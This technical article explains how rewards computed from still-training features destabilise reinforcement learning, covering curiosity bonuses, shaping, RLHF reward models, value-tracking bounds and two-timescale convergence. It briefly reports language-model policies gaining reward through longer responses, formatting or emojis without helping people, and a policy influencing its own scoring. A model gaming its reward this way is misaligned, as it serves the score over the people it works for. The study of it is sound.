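# Stability of reward signals computed from representations that change during training

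## What is a reward computed from features that are still being trained?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total reward. The reward is a number, usually set by a fixed rule, such as one point for winning a game or minus one for every step spent in a maze. Some systems instead compute it with a neural network that is still being trained while the agent learns, so the reward for the same action depends on when in training the agent takes it. Such rewards occur in exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, and in reward shaping, which adds small rewards to guide an agent toward a distant goal. They also occur when developers train a language model on scores read from its own internal states. Learning may become unstable when the objective changes, and an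 agent may earn more reward because the scoring changed, even though its behavior has not improved.

### Terms and notation

At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and arrives in a new state s′. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out. The robot's policy, π_θ(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, where θ is the set of weights that training adjusts.

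The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy, and many algorithms train a separate network, the critic, to estimate it.

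When the observation is an image or a text, a network called the encoder first turns it into a vector of numbers φ(s), known as its features or representation. A reward head g, with weights ψ, then turns the features into a single number. At point t in training the reward is therefore

r_t(s, a) = g_ψ(φ_t(s), a)

where ψ may change with t as well. Some rewards also depend on where the action leads, and then φ_t(s′) joins the inputs. The index t counts training updates, not the agent's steps through its environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, keeps separate counters for the two, because a system may collect many steps of experience under one version of the reward before it moves to the next.

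The policy's weights θ do not appear in the formula, but they can still affect the reward through the data used to train the encoder and head, or through layers the policy shares with the encoder. A reward is co-trained if its encoder or head changes while a policy trains on it. Feature drift is a narrower term for the change in a fixed input's features over training. Drift does not always change the reward. If the encoder doubles every feature and a linear head halves its weights, every reward stays the same. The reward can also change without drift if the head changes.

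Standard theory treats the reward computation as external to the agent. Sutton and Barto do so even when a robot or an animal computes its reward inside its own body, because the computation defines the task facing the agent and "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". A co-trained reward does not fully meet this condition. The policy cannot set the score to any value, but it has some influence over how the score is computed. How much influence it has, and by what route, depends on what changes the features.

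### What moves the features

In the simplest arrangement nothing moves them. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on a curiosity bonus, which is an example of an intrinsic reward, one that the learning system computes for itself. A network f, the forward model, takes the current observation and the action and predicts the features of the next observation. The reward is the squared error of the prediction:

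r_t = ‖f_t(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

The error tends to be large for transitions that the agent has seldom tried, so the bonus draws the policy toward them. One option in the study for the encoder φ is an image-processing network with fixed random weights, so a given screen has the same features throughout training. The reward is still co-trained because f, which belongs to the head in the notation above, keeps learning from the data the policy collects.

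Alternatively, the encoder can train on a loss of its own, using data that the policy has gathered. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, do this for a shaping reward. Their method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward, where the potential Φ(s) is an estimate of how close a state is to the goal. A network r_ψ scores an image of the state, and the potential is 0.9 times that score after a sigmoid function has squashed it into the range from 0 to 1. (At terminal states the potential is zero.) The network gets its training signal from a small vision language model, a model that handles both images and text:

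1. The system draws random pairs from the images that the agent has seen so far.
2. The vision language model receives each pair with a written description of the goal and picks the image that better fits it.
3. The scoring network trains on these choices, so that preferred images get higher scores.
4. The system recomputes the shaping reward of every transition in the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the policy learns.

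Updating the scoring network can change the reward for a transition that the agent recorded long ago. The policy affects the network only through the images the agent collects. For example, if the agent never opens a drawer, the network has no images of open drawers to learn from.

The reward is most tightly coupled to the policy when the policy's own updates change the features used to compute the reward. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model is the policy, its responses are the actions, and a separate reward model, trained beforehand on human comparisons of responses, scores them. The reward model usually stays frozen. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives it an additional input, the policy's last-layer hidden states, which are the vectors the language model computes just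 before it predicts the next word. The reward model first condenses the query and response into one vector. A small attention module uses that vector to pull information out of the policy's hidden states. The result is blended with the original vector, and a scoring head turns the blend into the reward. After each round of policy training, Huang and colleagues update only the reward model's attention module and scoring head.

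Even if those two parts were frozen as well, the reward for a fixed response would still change, because each policy update alters the hidden states that the policy computes for that response. The weight on the reward model's own vector is scheduled to fall from 1 to a set minimum along a cosine curve, so the policy's hidden states have almost no effect on the reward in the first rounds and much more in the last.

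Whether the rule for computing a reward changes during training depends on what we take the reward's input to be. Bahrpeyma distinguishes a reward rule whose parameters someone revises from a fixed rule applied to a changing input, and calls only the first dynamic. A reward that applies a frozen head to the policy's hidden states is a fixed rule if its input is the hidden state, but if its input is the text, the rule changes with every policy update. The text is the better choice here because it is the behaviour that the reward should judge. The encoder is then part of the rule, regardless of which model its weights belong to.

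*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) is harder to classify. It uses as its potential the agent's current estimate of a state's value, multiplied by a constant. The same network also determines the policy, because the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. One update therefore changes both the behaviour and the shaping reward, much as in the language-model case. Unlike in that case, the update aims at accurate value estimates and changes the policy only as a consequence.

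### Two reasons why a curiosity reward changes

A reward is non-stationary if it changes over time for the same input. Burda and colleagues name two sources of non-stationarity in a curiosity reward: the forward model learns, and the features may change. To see the difference, suppose an agent opens a door and the encoder describes the room behind it with two features.

| Point in training | Features of the room | Prediction | Reward |
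|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| After many visits, encoder unchanged | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 |
| Just after an encoder update | (0, 2) | (0.9, 0) | 4.81 |

The door, the action and the room are the same in every row.

An exploration bonus should fall as novel states become familiar, as this one does from 1 to 0.01. Otherwise it would keep rewarding the agent for opening the same door. That is why Burda and colleagues call this source of change "intrinsic to the method". It occurs even without a neural network. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) discusses a classical bonus of β/√N(s′), where N(s′) is the number of visits to the state so far and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Freezing N would make the reward stable,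 but the reward would no longer measure novelty.

The jump to 4.81 comes entirely from the change in how the encoder represents the room, not from how well the agent knows it. Training on this reward encourages the policy to return to a familiar place, at least until the forward model learns to predict the new features. If the encoder is still training, the forward model may have to relearn them repeatedly. Burda and colleagues therefore advise that feature change "should be minimized where possible".

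The qualification "where possible" matters because stability is only one of three desired properties. Features should also be compact, so that the forward model's prediction task is manageable, and sufficient, so that they keep all the important information. Raw pixels are stable and sufficient but far from compact. Features from a random network are stable but may leave out important information. The study also covers two kinds of learned features, neither of them stable. A variational autoencoder compresses images so that another network can reconstruct them. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that predicts which action led from one observation to the next, and they may miss things that the agent cannot immediately affect. Every option has a drawback, so the choice has to rest on experiments.

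Some of the disturbance comes from changes in scale, which are easier to correct. If all features and predictions double, squared errors quadruple. Burda and colleagues divide the rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of their discounted sum, and also normalise the features. These steps control the overall size of the reward, but they cannot restore the ranking when an encoder update makes a well-known room look more novel than an unknown one.

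A count-based bonus has to change as visits accumulate. Creus Castanyer and colleagues handle this change differently, by adding the visit counts to the agent's observation so that the bonus is a fixed function of what the agent observes. If the counts are hidden, the best action for a given observation can change over time. A table of counts or a compact summary of it is a feasible input for a small maze, but the weights of a large encoder are much harder to supply.

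### Moving value targets and wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning has a better-known moving-target problem, which exists even when the reward never changes. Many algorithms train the critic by bootstrapping, that is, they build the training target partly from the critic's own estimates. In a common version the target is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where Q(s′, a′) is the critic's estimate for action a′ in the next state and the maximum runs over the possible actions. As Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains, the target contains the model's own prediction and so changes whenever the estimator does. Sutton and Barto point out that this happens even if the policy stays the same. The policy usually does not, which adds another shift: *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), a study of why networks lose their ability to learn during reinforcement learning, treats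 the changing distribution of data and the bootstrapped targets as the two sources of non-stationarity. Neither of them requires a changing reward.

Suppose a single state leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1 at each step, with γ = 0.9. The correct value of that state is 10. If a critic starts at zero and sets its estimate equal to each new target, the targets are 1, 1.9, 2.71, and so on, and they approach 10. The correct value stays the same while the targets change. But if the reward is computed from features that are still being trained, and it falls from 1 to 0.5 along the way, the correct value itself falls to 5.

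The two problems can also occur separately in practice. One of the algorithms that Huang and colleagues build on has no critic and instead compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same query. This calculation involves no bootstrapping, but the reward still changes as the policy's hidden states change.

A reward can also be stable but wrong. Bahrpeyma describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress toward a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. Keeping the reward rule fixed would not have prevented this. Freezing an encoder likewise ensures that the same behaviour keeps the same features, but those features may still not capture what the designer cares about.

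In language-model training, reducing one of these two issues can worsen the other. A frozen reward model has learned from a limited set of human comparisons. As the policy changes, its responses become less like the text in that set, and the reward model's errors grow. Huang and colleagues cite reports of policies that gain reward through longer responses, markdown formatting or emojis without serving people any better. They therefore let the reward change with the policy, but a given response then no longer has a fixed score.

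## How does a changing reward disturb the learning of values and policies?

A critic needs many updates before its estimates settle. If the reward changes in the meantime, the correct values change too, and the critic's estimates lag behind them. The lag depends on the size of each change, the discount factor and the speed at which the critic learns.

### How far the value estimates fall behind

If an update to the encoder or the head changes the reward of every state and action by at most δ, the return of a fixed policy changes by at most δ at the first step, γδ at the second and so on, for a total of at most δ/(1 − γ). This bound holds for every policy, so it also holds for the best achievable return. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) proves it for optimal values. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, one update can change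 the optimal values by as much as 1.

The critic does not reach the new values at once. The simplest case is value iteration, in which the algorithm keeps a table of estimates for all states and actions and repeatedly replaces each entry with its bootstrapped target. Each sweep through the table multiplies the largest error by γ or less. If the reward changes after every sweep, the largest error e_t obeys

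e_{t+1} ≤ γe_t + δ/(1 − γ)

where γe_t is what remains of the old error and δ/(1 − γ) is the distance that the correct values have just moved. In the long run the error can be as large as

δ/(1 − γ)²

which is 100 in the example. A single state that leads back to itself, with a reward that rises by 0.01 at every update, approaches exactly this error. A reward confined to the range from 0 to 1 cannot rise forever, but one climb is enough to do damage. If the reward goes from 0 to 1 over 100 updates, the estimate at the end is about 37, while the correct value is 100. Once the reward stops changing, the error halves about every 69 updates.

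*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) derives a recursion of the same form for a broader class of algorithms, with extra terms for sampling noise and approximation error.

A reward that fluctuates around a fixed level is easier to follow than one that keeps moving in the same direction. Csáji and Monostori study rewards that eventually stay within δ of some base reward, so δ here limits the total deviation instead of the change per update. They prove that Q-learning, which updates one table entry at a time from sampled experience, ends up within 4δ/(1 − γ)² of the correct values for the base reward. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 4, while a reward of 1 forever is worth 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 400, which guarantees nothing because a reward of 1 forever is then worth only 100.

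The bound is this loose partly because it covers update rules that overshoot. In one of Csáji and Monostori's examples, two rules alternate, one pulling an estimate toward 1 and the other toward −1, and the estimate goes from 0 to 1.9, then −3.61, then 5.15. Tabular value iteration cannot do this, because raising a reward or an estimate never lowers a target. Its estimates end up between the optimal values for the base reward minus δ and those for the base reward plus δ, which puts them within δ/(1 − γ) of the correct values, or 1 in the earlier example. A neural network lacks this guarantee, because a gradient step that raises one estimate may lower another.

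### When drift changes the best action

A large error in the values need not produce a bad policy. In a continuing task, one that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value and leaves the ranking of policies as it was. If the table starts out correct and all rewards then rise by 0.01 per update, value iteration underestimates every entry by the same amount, and the agent still picks the right actions. Only uneven drift misleads it. (This does not carry over to tasks that can end early. There, a bonus of 0.1 per step makes it worthwhile to prolong the episode, and a penalty of 0.1 makes it worthwhile to finish.)

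Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between action A, with a reward of 0.50, and action B, with a reward of 0.49. At γ = 0.99, always choosing A is worth 50 and always choosing B is worth 49. An update that lowers A's reward by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.01 makes B the better choice. An update that raises both rewards by 0.01 raises the optimal value by 1 but doesn't change which action is better.

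The action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the runner-up, determines how much uneven drift can occur before a policy stops being optimal. Zhang and colleagues show that if no action's optimal value moves by more than ε, the gap shrinks by at most 2ε. The best action therefore stays the best as long as ε is less than half the gap. Csáji and Monostori cite a related result that if the critic's errors are below some positive threshold, always taking the action with the highest estimated value is exactly optimal. But the threshold may be tiny. In the example with A and B, the gap is only 0.01 because an agent that chooses B once can return to A at the next step.

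The size of the drift is thus a poor guide to the harm it does. Zhang and colleagues built small ring-shaped environments in which they could compute the optimal values exactly. For a similar total amount of drift, the values deviated more when the drift sped up and slowed down than when it was steady. They then added a controller to standard algorithms that lowers the learning rate when the estimated drift is large or erratic, and slows the target network when the two best actions are nearly tied. In a simulated lunar landing task with noisy drift, the controller raised the final score of DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, from 105 to 263. It can also lower scores early in training. With another algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), the agent scored −150 with the controller and −41 without it halfway through training, but finished at 224 with it and 14 without it. The experimenters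 imposed the drift in these tests, so the policy had no influence on it.

### What a rotation of the features does to the reward

The bounds are useful only if δ is small, and a seemingly modest change in the encoder can make it large. For example, if the head is linear with weights (1, 0), the reward is the first feature, so a state with features (1, 0) has a reward of 1. If training rotates the feature vector by an angle θ while the head stays fixed, the reward becomes cos θ.

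| Rotation | Features | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 |

Rotating the features of all states by the same angle loses no information. Every length and every angle between two states stays the same, and a head that rotated with the features would give exactly the old rewards. But a fixed head may reverse the ranking of states. A second state with the features (0, −1) starts with a reward of 0. After a rotation of 90 degrees, its reward is 1, while the first state's reward has fallen to 0. The same can happen when a reward head stays fixed while a language model's hidden states change.

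A reward based on distance, such as −‖φ(s) − φ(goal)‖, does not change when all the features rotate together, provided the system recomputes the goal's features with the current encoder. Distortion, however, can change which states are closer to the goal. Suppose the goal is at (0, 0), state A is at (1, 0) and state B is at (0, 1.5). A is closer at first, but if training doubles the first feature, A moves to a distance of 2 and B becomes closer. The curiosity bonus is also a distance, but a rotation does change it, because the forward model still predicts the old features.

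### Separating better behaviour from a changed reward

With a co-trained reward, a rising return may reflect better behaviour, a changed score or both. Write J(π, r) for the expected return of policy π under reward r. The change from an old policy and reward (π₁, r₁) to a new pair (π₂, r₂) splits exactly into two parts:

J(π₂, r₂) − J(π₁, r₁) = [J(π₂, r₁) − J(π₁, r₁)] + [J(π₂, r₂) − J(π₂, r₁)]

The first bracket is the policy's improvement under the old reward, and the second is the change in reward under the new policy. By the argument above, one update contributes at most δ/(1 − γ) to the second bracket. In the running example, the return could therefore rise by 1 per update with no change in behaviour.

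To measure the two parts, a developer saves a copy of the encoder and head before an update, stores episodes from both policies, and scores all of them with both versions of the reward. The stored record has to be the raw observations or text, because saved features would fix the old encoder's output in place. If the reward reads the policy's own hidden states, the saved copy must include the old policy's weights as well. The result might look like this:

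| | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy's episodes | 10 | 14 |
| New policy's episodes | 11 | 16 |

The training curve rises from 10 to 16. Measured by the old reward, better behaviour accounts for only 1 of those 6 points, and the change of reward accounts for the other 5. Measured by the new reward, better behaviour accounts for 2 points and the change of reward for 4. The splits differ because the update raised the score of the new policy's behaviour by more than that of the old policy's. This could mean that the policy has begun to influence its own scoring, or only that it has adapted to the new reward.

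*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) applies a simpler form of the re-scoring idea to reward models that learn from preferences between pieces of behaviour while the policy trains on their rewards. For each stored transition, it computes the variance of the predicted reward across successive versions of the reward model. In simulated walking tasks, an extra training objective that makes the reward model's features consistent over time helped most when preference labels were scarce. When policies trained with and without this objective performed more similarly, their reward variance was also similar, and the paper presents stability as a partial explanation for the better policies. Comparing rankings would reveal a change in the order of rewards, which variance cannot distinguish from a harmless shift of all rewards.

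Re-scoring also does not show which version of the reward is right. If a new reward model has corrected a mistake, progress under the old reward is the wrong thing to look for. And since an exploration bonus is meant to fade, the return can fall even when the agent explores very well. To tell whether the agent has improved, a developer needs a measure whose definition stays fixed during training, such as the number of rooms reached or the task's own score.

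### Old rewards in the replay buffer

An agent that learns from a replay buffer may train on several versions of the reward at once. Suppose it tried action A early on, when the reward for A was 1, and action B later, when the reward for B was 0.8. The reward for A has since dropped to 0.5. If the buffer stores each reward as first computed, the critic learns a higher value for A, although B now has the higher reward.

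*PEBBLE* (2021), a method for training agents on human preferences, handles these stale rewards the way Müller and Kudenko handle their shaping reward. It relabels the whole buffer each time the reward model changes, which stabilised learning and greatly improved performance. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same technique with a reward model trained on a language model's preferences.

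*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests what happens without relabelling. The method starts from low-quality experience labelled with a reward of zero. Performance on a simulated walking task suffered when those zeros stayed in the buffer throughout training. This is a severe test because the zeros were rough guesses from the start, whereas gradual drift leaves labels that were once correct.

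The alternative is to discard old data. On-policy algorithms learn only from experience collected by the current or a very recent policy, so few of their rewards are out of date. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, describes the on-policy algorithm PPO as more robust to changing rewards than SAC, which is efficient because it reuses old experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a similar argument for preferring policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, to methods that derive the policy from learned values. However, discarding old data means the agent must interact with its environment far more.

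Relabelling brings every reward in the buffer up to date, but the critic's weights still reflect values learned from earlier rewards. Those values enter every bootstrapped target until further updates replace them, so the lag computed above remains.

### Rewards that depend on something the agent cannot observe

Even if the critic learned instantly, a changing reward could limit an agent that does not observe what the reward depends on. Creus Castanyer and colleagues illustrate this with a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. If action A gives a reward of 1 on odd steps, action B gives 1 on even steps, and every other action gives 0, the reward looks unstable to an agent that does not observe whether the step is odd or even, and any fixed rule it follows will average at most 0.5 per step. An agent that does observe this sees a regular reward and can average 1.

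The first agent faces a partially observable decision process, in which the best action depends on information missing from the observation. Exploration bonuses create this situation because they depend on visit counts or model weights that the agent does not see. The best policy may then need memory, but most algorithms look for a policy without memory.

Adding the visit counts to the observation is one case of a general remedy that Creus Castanyer and colleagues call SOFE (Stationary Objectives For Exploration). In SOFE, the agent observes whatever numbers determine the current bonus. Another bonus rewards states that have low probability under a Gaussian model of past visits, and for this one SOFE adds the model's mean and variance to the observation. A third bonus, E3B, measures how unusual a state's features are compared with those seen earlier in the episode. It uses a matrix that summarises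 the earlier features, and SOFE adds that matrix or its diagonal to the observation.

Adding the numbers that determine the reward to the agent's observations restores an ordinary Markov decision process only if their next values depend only on their current values and the latest transition. Counts meet this condition because each step adds one to a single entry. An encoder trained on random batches from a replay buffer does not, unless the agent also observes the buffer and the state of the optimiser. When applied to E3B, SOFE treats the matrix as the only part of the reward that changes, so the agent cannot observe any drift in the encoder that produces the features.

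Where the condition holds, the results are mostly good. Agents covered more ground with SOFE than with the same bonus alone, both in mazes without goals and in a large 3D map with lava, water and jump pads. In a maze where the only task reward came after 75 coordinated actions, PPO and A2C, another on-policy algorithm, came close to optimal performance only with SOFE. So did a version of PPO with a recurrent network, even though its memory could in principle have allowed it to learn to count without SOFE. In procedurally generated mazes with image observations, E3B reached the goal consistently only when SOFE supplied the matrix.

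The comparison with DeRL, a method that trains separate policies for exploring and for solving the task, is less clear. On DeepSea, a grid problem that gets harder as the grid grows, the DQN version of SOFE scored 0.70, 0.65 and 0.42 on the three largest sizes, compared with 0.40, 0.53 and 0.10 for the DQN version of DeRL. DeRL matched or beat SOFE on the two smallest sizes. With A2C, SOFE did worse than DeRL on four of the five sizes. Observing the reward's hidden state removes one obstacle, but the agent then has to learn a policy over a much larger set of inputs, which some algorithms do better than others.

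### A reward trained against the policy

In adversarial imitation learning, the reward changes by design. A discriminator network learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward the more its actions look like the expert's. As the agent improves, the discriminator must learn new differences, which changes the reward again. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied a version that learns from a replay buffer of transitions stored without rewards. Their system computes the reward with the newest discriminator whenever it draws a transition, so outdated rewards cannot explain the difficulties they found.

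Their analysis divides the learned reward into a stationary part, which varies from one state to another, and a non-stationary part, which varies over training. Variance in either part adds variance to the critic's estimates, especially when the discount factor is high, because errors then accumulate over more steps. Rescaling can control the stationary part, since its spread can be estimated from past data, but past data predict the non-stationary part poorly.

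Blondé and colleagues tried two kinds of rescaling on simulated robots. One divides returns by running statistics, and the other, Pop-Art, is a method for learning values across very different reward scales. Neither improved on the unscaled version, and both did significantly worse on two walking and hopping robots. They suggest that the running statistics still contain rewards from earlier versions of the discriminator. This slows the critic's adaptation early in training, when it matters most, and brings back stale rewards that the system was designed to avoid. Burda and colleagues rescale their curiosity rewards in a similar way, so rescaling does not always fail.

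A penalty on the discriminator's gradient made far more difference. It adds the term

λ E[(‖∇D(s, a)‖ − k)²]

to the discriminator's loss, where D(s, a) is the estimated probability that the expert produced the action, λ sets the weight of the penalty and k is the desired size of the gradient. A small change in state or action can then change the reward only a little. The agents had 10 expert demonstrations per task. Without the penalty they learned almost nothing on any but the easiest task, and two other common ways of restraining a discriminator left them far below the expert. With it, they came close to the expert's returns.

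The on-policy version of the method reached peak performance without the penalty, and did so sooner than with it on two of five robots, although the penalty helped on the most complex one, a humanoid. Both versions train the reward against the policy, so a changing reward alone cannot explain why the off-policy version failed without the penalty. Blondé and colleagues attribute that failure to bootstrapping. A discriminator that fits the expert's data too closely produces narrow peaks in the reward, bootstrapped targets pass those peaks on to the critic, and the policy shifts toward them. Averaging over a long episode would have smoothed out the peaks.

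The penalty limits how sharply the reward varies between neighbouring inputs, but not how fast it changes over time, so the experiments support smooth rewards more directly than slowly changing ones. This particular penalty may also be unnecessary. A later study of more than 500,000 trained agents, which Blondé and colleagues discuss, found that general-purpose regularisers such as dropout and weight decay often work about as well.

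### Features that make moving targets easier to follow

The critic's own features affect how well it keeps up. Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, analyse a critic whose last layer is linear, so that its estimate is wᵀφ for a weight vector w. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ and b_t the average of φ times the current target. The ideal weights at time t are Σ⁻¹b_t. If e is the difference between the actual and the ideal weights, and training follows the gradient in continuous time with Σ held fixed, then

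d‖e‖²/dt = −4eᵀΣe − 2eᵀΣ⁻¹(db_t/dt)

The term with eᵀΣe always shrinks the error. The other term comes from the movement of the targets and can increase it.

For features with zero mean, how closely the weights follow a moving ideal depends on how the features' variance is spread across directions. Along a direction with variance v, the error decays at the rate 2v, so if the ideal weight moves at a steady speed u, the actual weight trails it by u/(2v). With two features of variance 1, both weights trail by u/2. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1, which have the same total, the weights trail by about u/4 and 5u. Isotropic features, which have equal variance in all directions, therefore minimize the largest lag for a given total variance. Saheb Pasand and colleagues also argue that the features should be Gaussian, because extreme values are then rare and seldom cause sudden jumps in the error.

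One method pushes the features towards a Gaussian distribution by projecting them onto random directions and penalising each projection for departing from a Gaussian. With PQN, a recent Q-learning algorithm, this improved the area under the learning curve on 51 of 57 Atari games, with a median gain of 138%. Equalising the variances alone was less effective. PPO also improved, but by less, possibly because it learns from fresher data.

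The Atari games have fixed rewards, so the moving targets came from bootstrapping and the changing policy. The theory should also apply to a changing reward, since b_t does not depend on why the target moves. The assumption of a fixed Σ is more restrictive when the critic shares its encoder with the reward, because most feature drift changes Σ, although a rotation of isotropic features changes only b_t.

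Moving targets may matter less than these results suggest, at least while the reward is fixed. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of moving targets using small problems with known solutions. They controlled how fast the targets moved by mixing each new target with the old estimate in different proportions. For most networks, using the new target alone gave the fastest learning and the best final performance. Only the two smallest networks did slightly better with slower targets. Shifts in the training data also had little relation to performance. They conclude that limited data and limited network capacity do more harm.

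This agrees with the tracking bound. With a fixed reward, δ is zero and so is the long-run lag. When the reward drifts, slowing the critic's targets increases the worst-case lag. With mixing at α = 0.1, each update multiplies the error by 0.999 instead of 0.99, and the worst-case lag at δ = 0.01 grows from 100 to 1,000. Slowing the reward reduces the lag in proportion to δ, which is the reason for giving the reward a lower learning rate than the critic.

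## When do separate learning speeds guarantee convergence?

The bounds so far treat the reward's drift as given. With a co-trained reward, the policy's data can cause the drift, and the changed reward then changes the policy. Two-timescale stochastic approximation, the theory of two noisy updates that depend on each other and run at different speeds, gives conditions under which such a loop converges.

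### The two updates and their step sizes

Let x_k stand for the weights that determine the reward after k updates, and y_k for the weights of the policy. The updates are

x_{k+1} = x_k + a_k [h(x_k, y_k) + noise]

y_{k+1} = y_k + b_k [g(x_k, y_k) + noise]

where h is the average direction in which training moves the reward weights and g is the average direction of a policy update. If an encoder learns from the policy's data, h depends on y because the policy determines which data arrive. The noise comes from learning on random samples. The step sizes a_k and b_k, which are the two learning rates, must meet three conditions:

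- Each sequence has an infinite sum. Otherwise an update could run out of movement before it arrives.
- The squares of each sequence have a finite sum, which keeps the accumulated noise finite.
- The ratio b_k/a_k tends to zero, so the policy becomes ever slower relative to the reward.

The choice a_k = k^−0.6 and b_k = k^−0.9 meets all three conditions. Both sums are infinite because neither sequence shrinks faster than 1/k, the squares k^−1.2 and k^−1.8 have finite sums, and the ratio b_k/a_k = k^−0.3 goes to zero. But the ratio falls slowly: after 1,000 updates the policy's step is still about an eighth of the reward's, and it takes 4.6 million updates to reach a hundredth.

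### Borkar's argument

Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed such a pair by comparing it with differential equations. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the theorem before generalising it. The argument has five steps:

1. Replace the noisy updates with smooth motion. Let the step sizes measure time, so that an update with a step size of 0.01 takes 0.01 units. As the steps shrink, the noise averages out and x follows the equation x′ = h(x, y), where x′ is the rate at which x changes.
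2. Treat the policy as constant. With the step sizes above, a million updates take about 626 units of time on the reward's clock and only 30 on the policy's. Late in training, y hardly moves during the time that x needs to settle.
3. Let the reward settle. For a fixed y, x approaches a point λ(y), the reward weights that training would reach if the policy never changed again.
4. Put this point into the policy's equation, which becomes y′ = g(λ(y), y). The reward no longer appears as a separate variable.
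5. If every solution of this equation leads to the same point ȳ, the policy converges to ȳ and the reward to λ(ȳ), with probability one.

Separate learning speeds have the same effect as a nested loop that retrains the encoder to convergence after every policy update, but without pausing policy updates while the encoder converges.

Besides the conditions on the step sizes, the theorem makes these assumptions:

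- The functions h and g are Lipschitz, meaning that their outputs change at most in proportion to a change in their inputs.
- The noise has mean zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance grows no faster than the squared size of the weights.
- The weights stay bounded throughout training.
- For every fixed policy, the reward's equation has a unique stable resting point λ(y), and λ is itself Lipschitz.
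- The policy's equation, with λ(y) in it, has a unique resting point that attracts every starting point.

The developer chooses the step sizes, but whether the weights stay bounded depends on how training goes, and many proofs assume that they do. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that the weights stay bounded in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*. They also allow noise from a Markov chain, which suits reinforcement learning better because each state depends on the one before. A key step in their proof shows that the size of the fast weights never exceeds a constant multiple of one plus the largest size the slow weights have reached so far. Their theorem still requires both unique resting points.

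Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that the reward and policy become consistent with each other. At the limit, the encoder fits the data that policy ȳ collects, and the resulting reward no longer changes the policy.

### A loop that a slower policy cures, and one that it cannot

Two linear examples show why the last assumption matters. In both, x is a reward feature and y is the policy's tendency toward some behaviour, with a resting point where both are zero. The constant ε is how fast the policy changes relative to the feature.

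In the restraining loop,

x′ = −x + y

y′ = ε(2y − 3x)

the feature moves toward the policy's current behaviour. The policy tends to do more of what it already does, which gives the term 2y, but the feature lowers the reward for that behaviour, which gives −3x. Once the feature has caught up, x equals y and the policy's equation becomes y′ = −εy, so the behaviour returns to zero. If the feature lags too far behind, the restraint comes too late.

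A pair of linear equations like this is stable if the matrix of its coefficients has a negative trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) and a positive determinant. Here the trace is 2ε − 1 and the determinant is −2ε + 3ε = ε, so the loop is stable only for ε < 0.5. At ε = 0.1, both variables return to zero without oscillating. At ε = 0.5, they oscillate at a constant size. At ε = 1, each cycle lasts about 7.3 units of time and is about 38 times larger than the one before.

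A curiosity bonus creates a similar loop, because the bonus for a region falls as the forward model learns from the policy's visits. If the policy learns much faster than the model, the agent may rush to one region, leave it late and then visit another too much.

In the reinforcing loop,

x′ = −x + 2y

y′ = ε(−y + x)

each variable would return to zero if the other stayed there. However, the feature rises to twice the policy's tendency, and the policy then moves to match the feature. With a settled feature, x = 2y and y′ = ε(−y + 2y) = εy, so any deviation grows. The determinant is ε − 2ε = −ε, which is negative at every speed.

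| ε | Growth rate per unit of time | Growth rate per unit of policy learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.98 |

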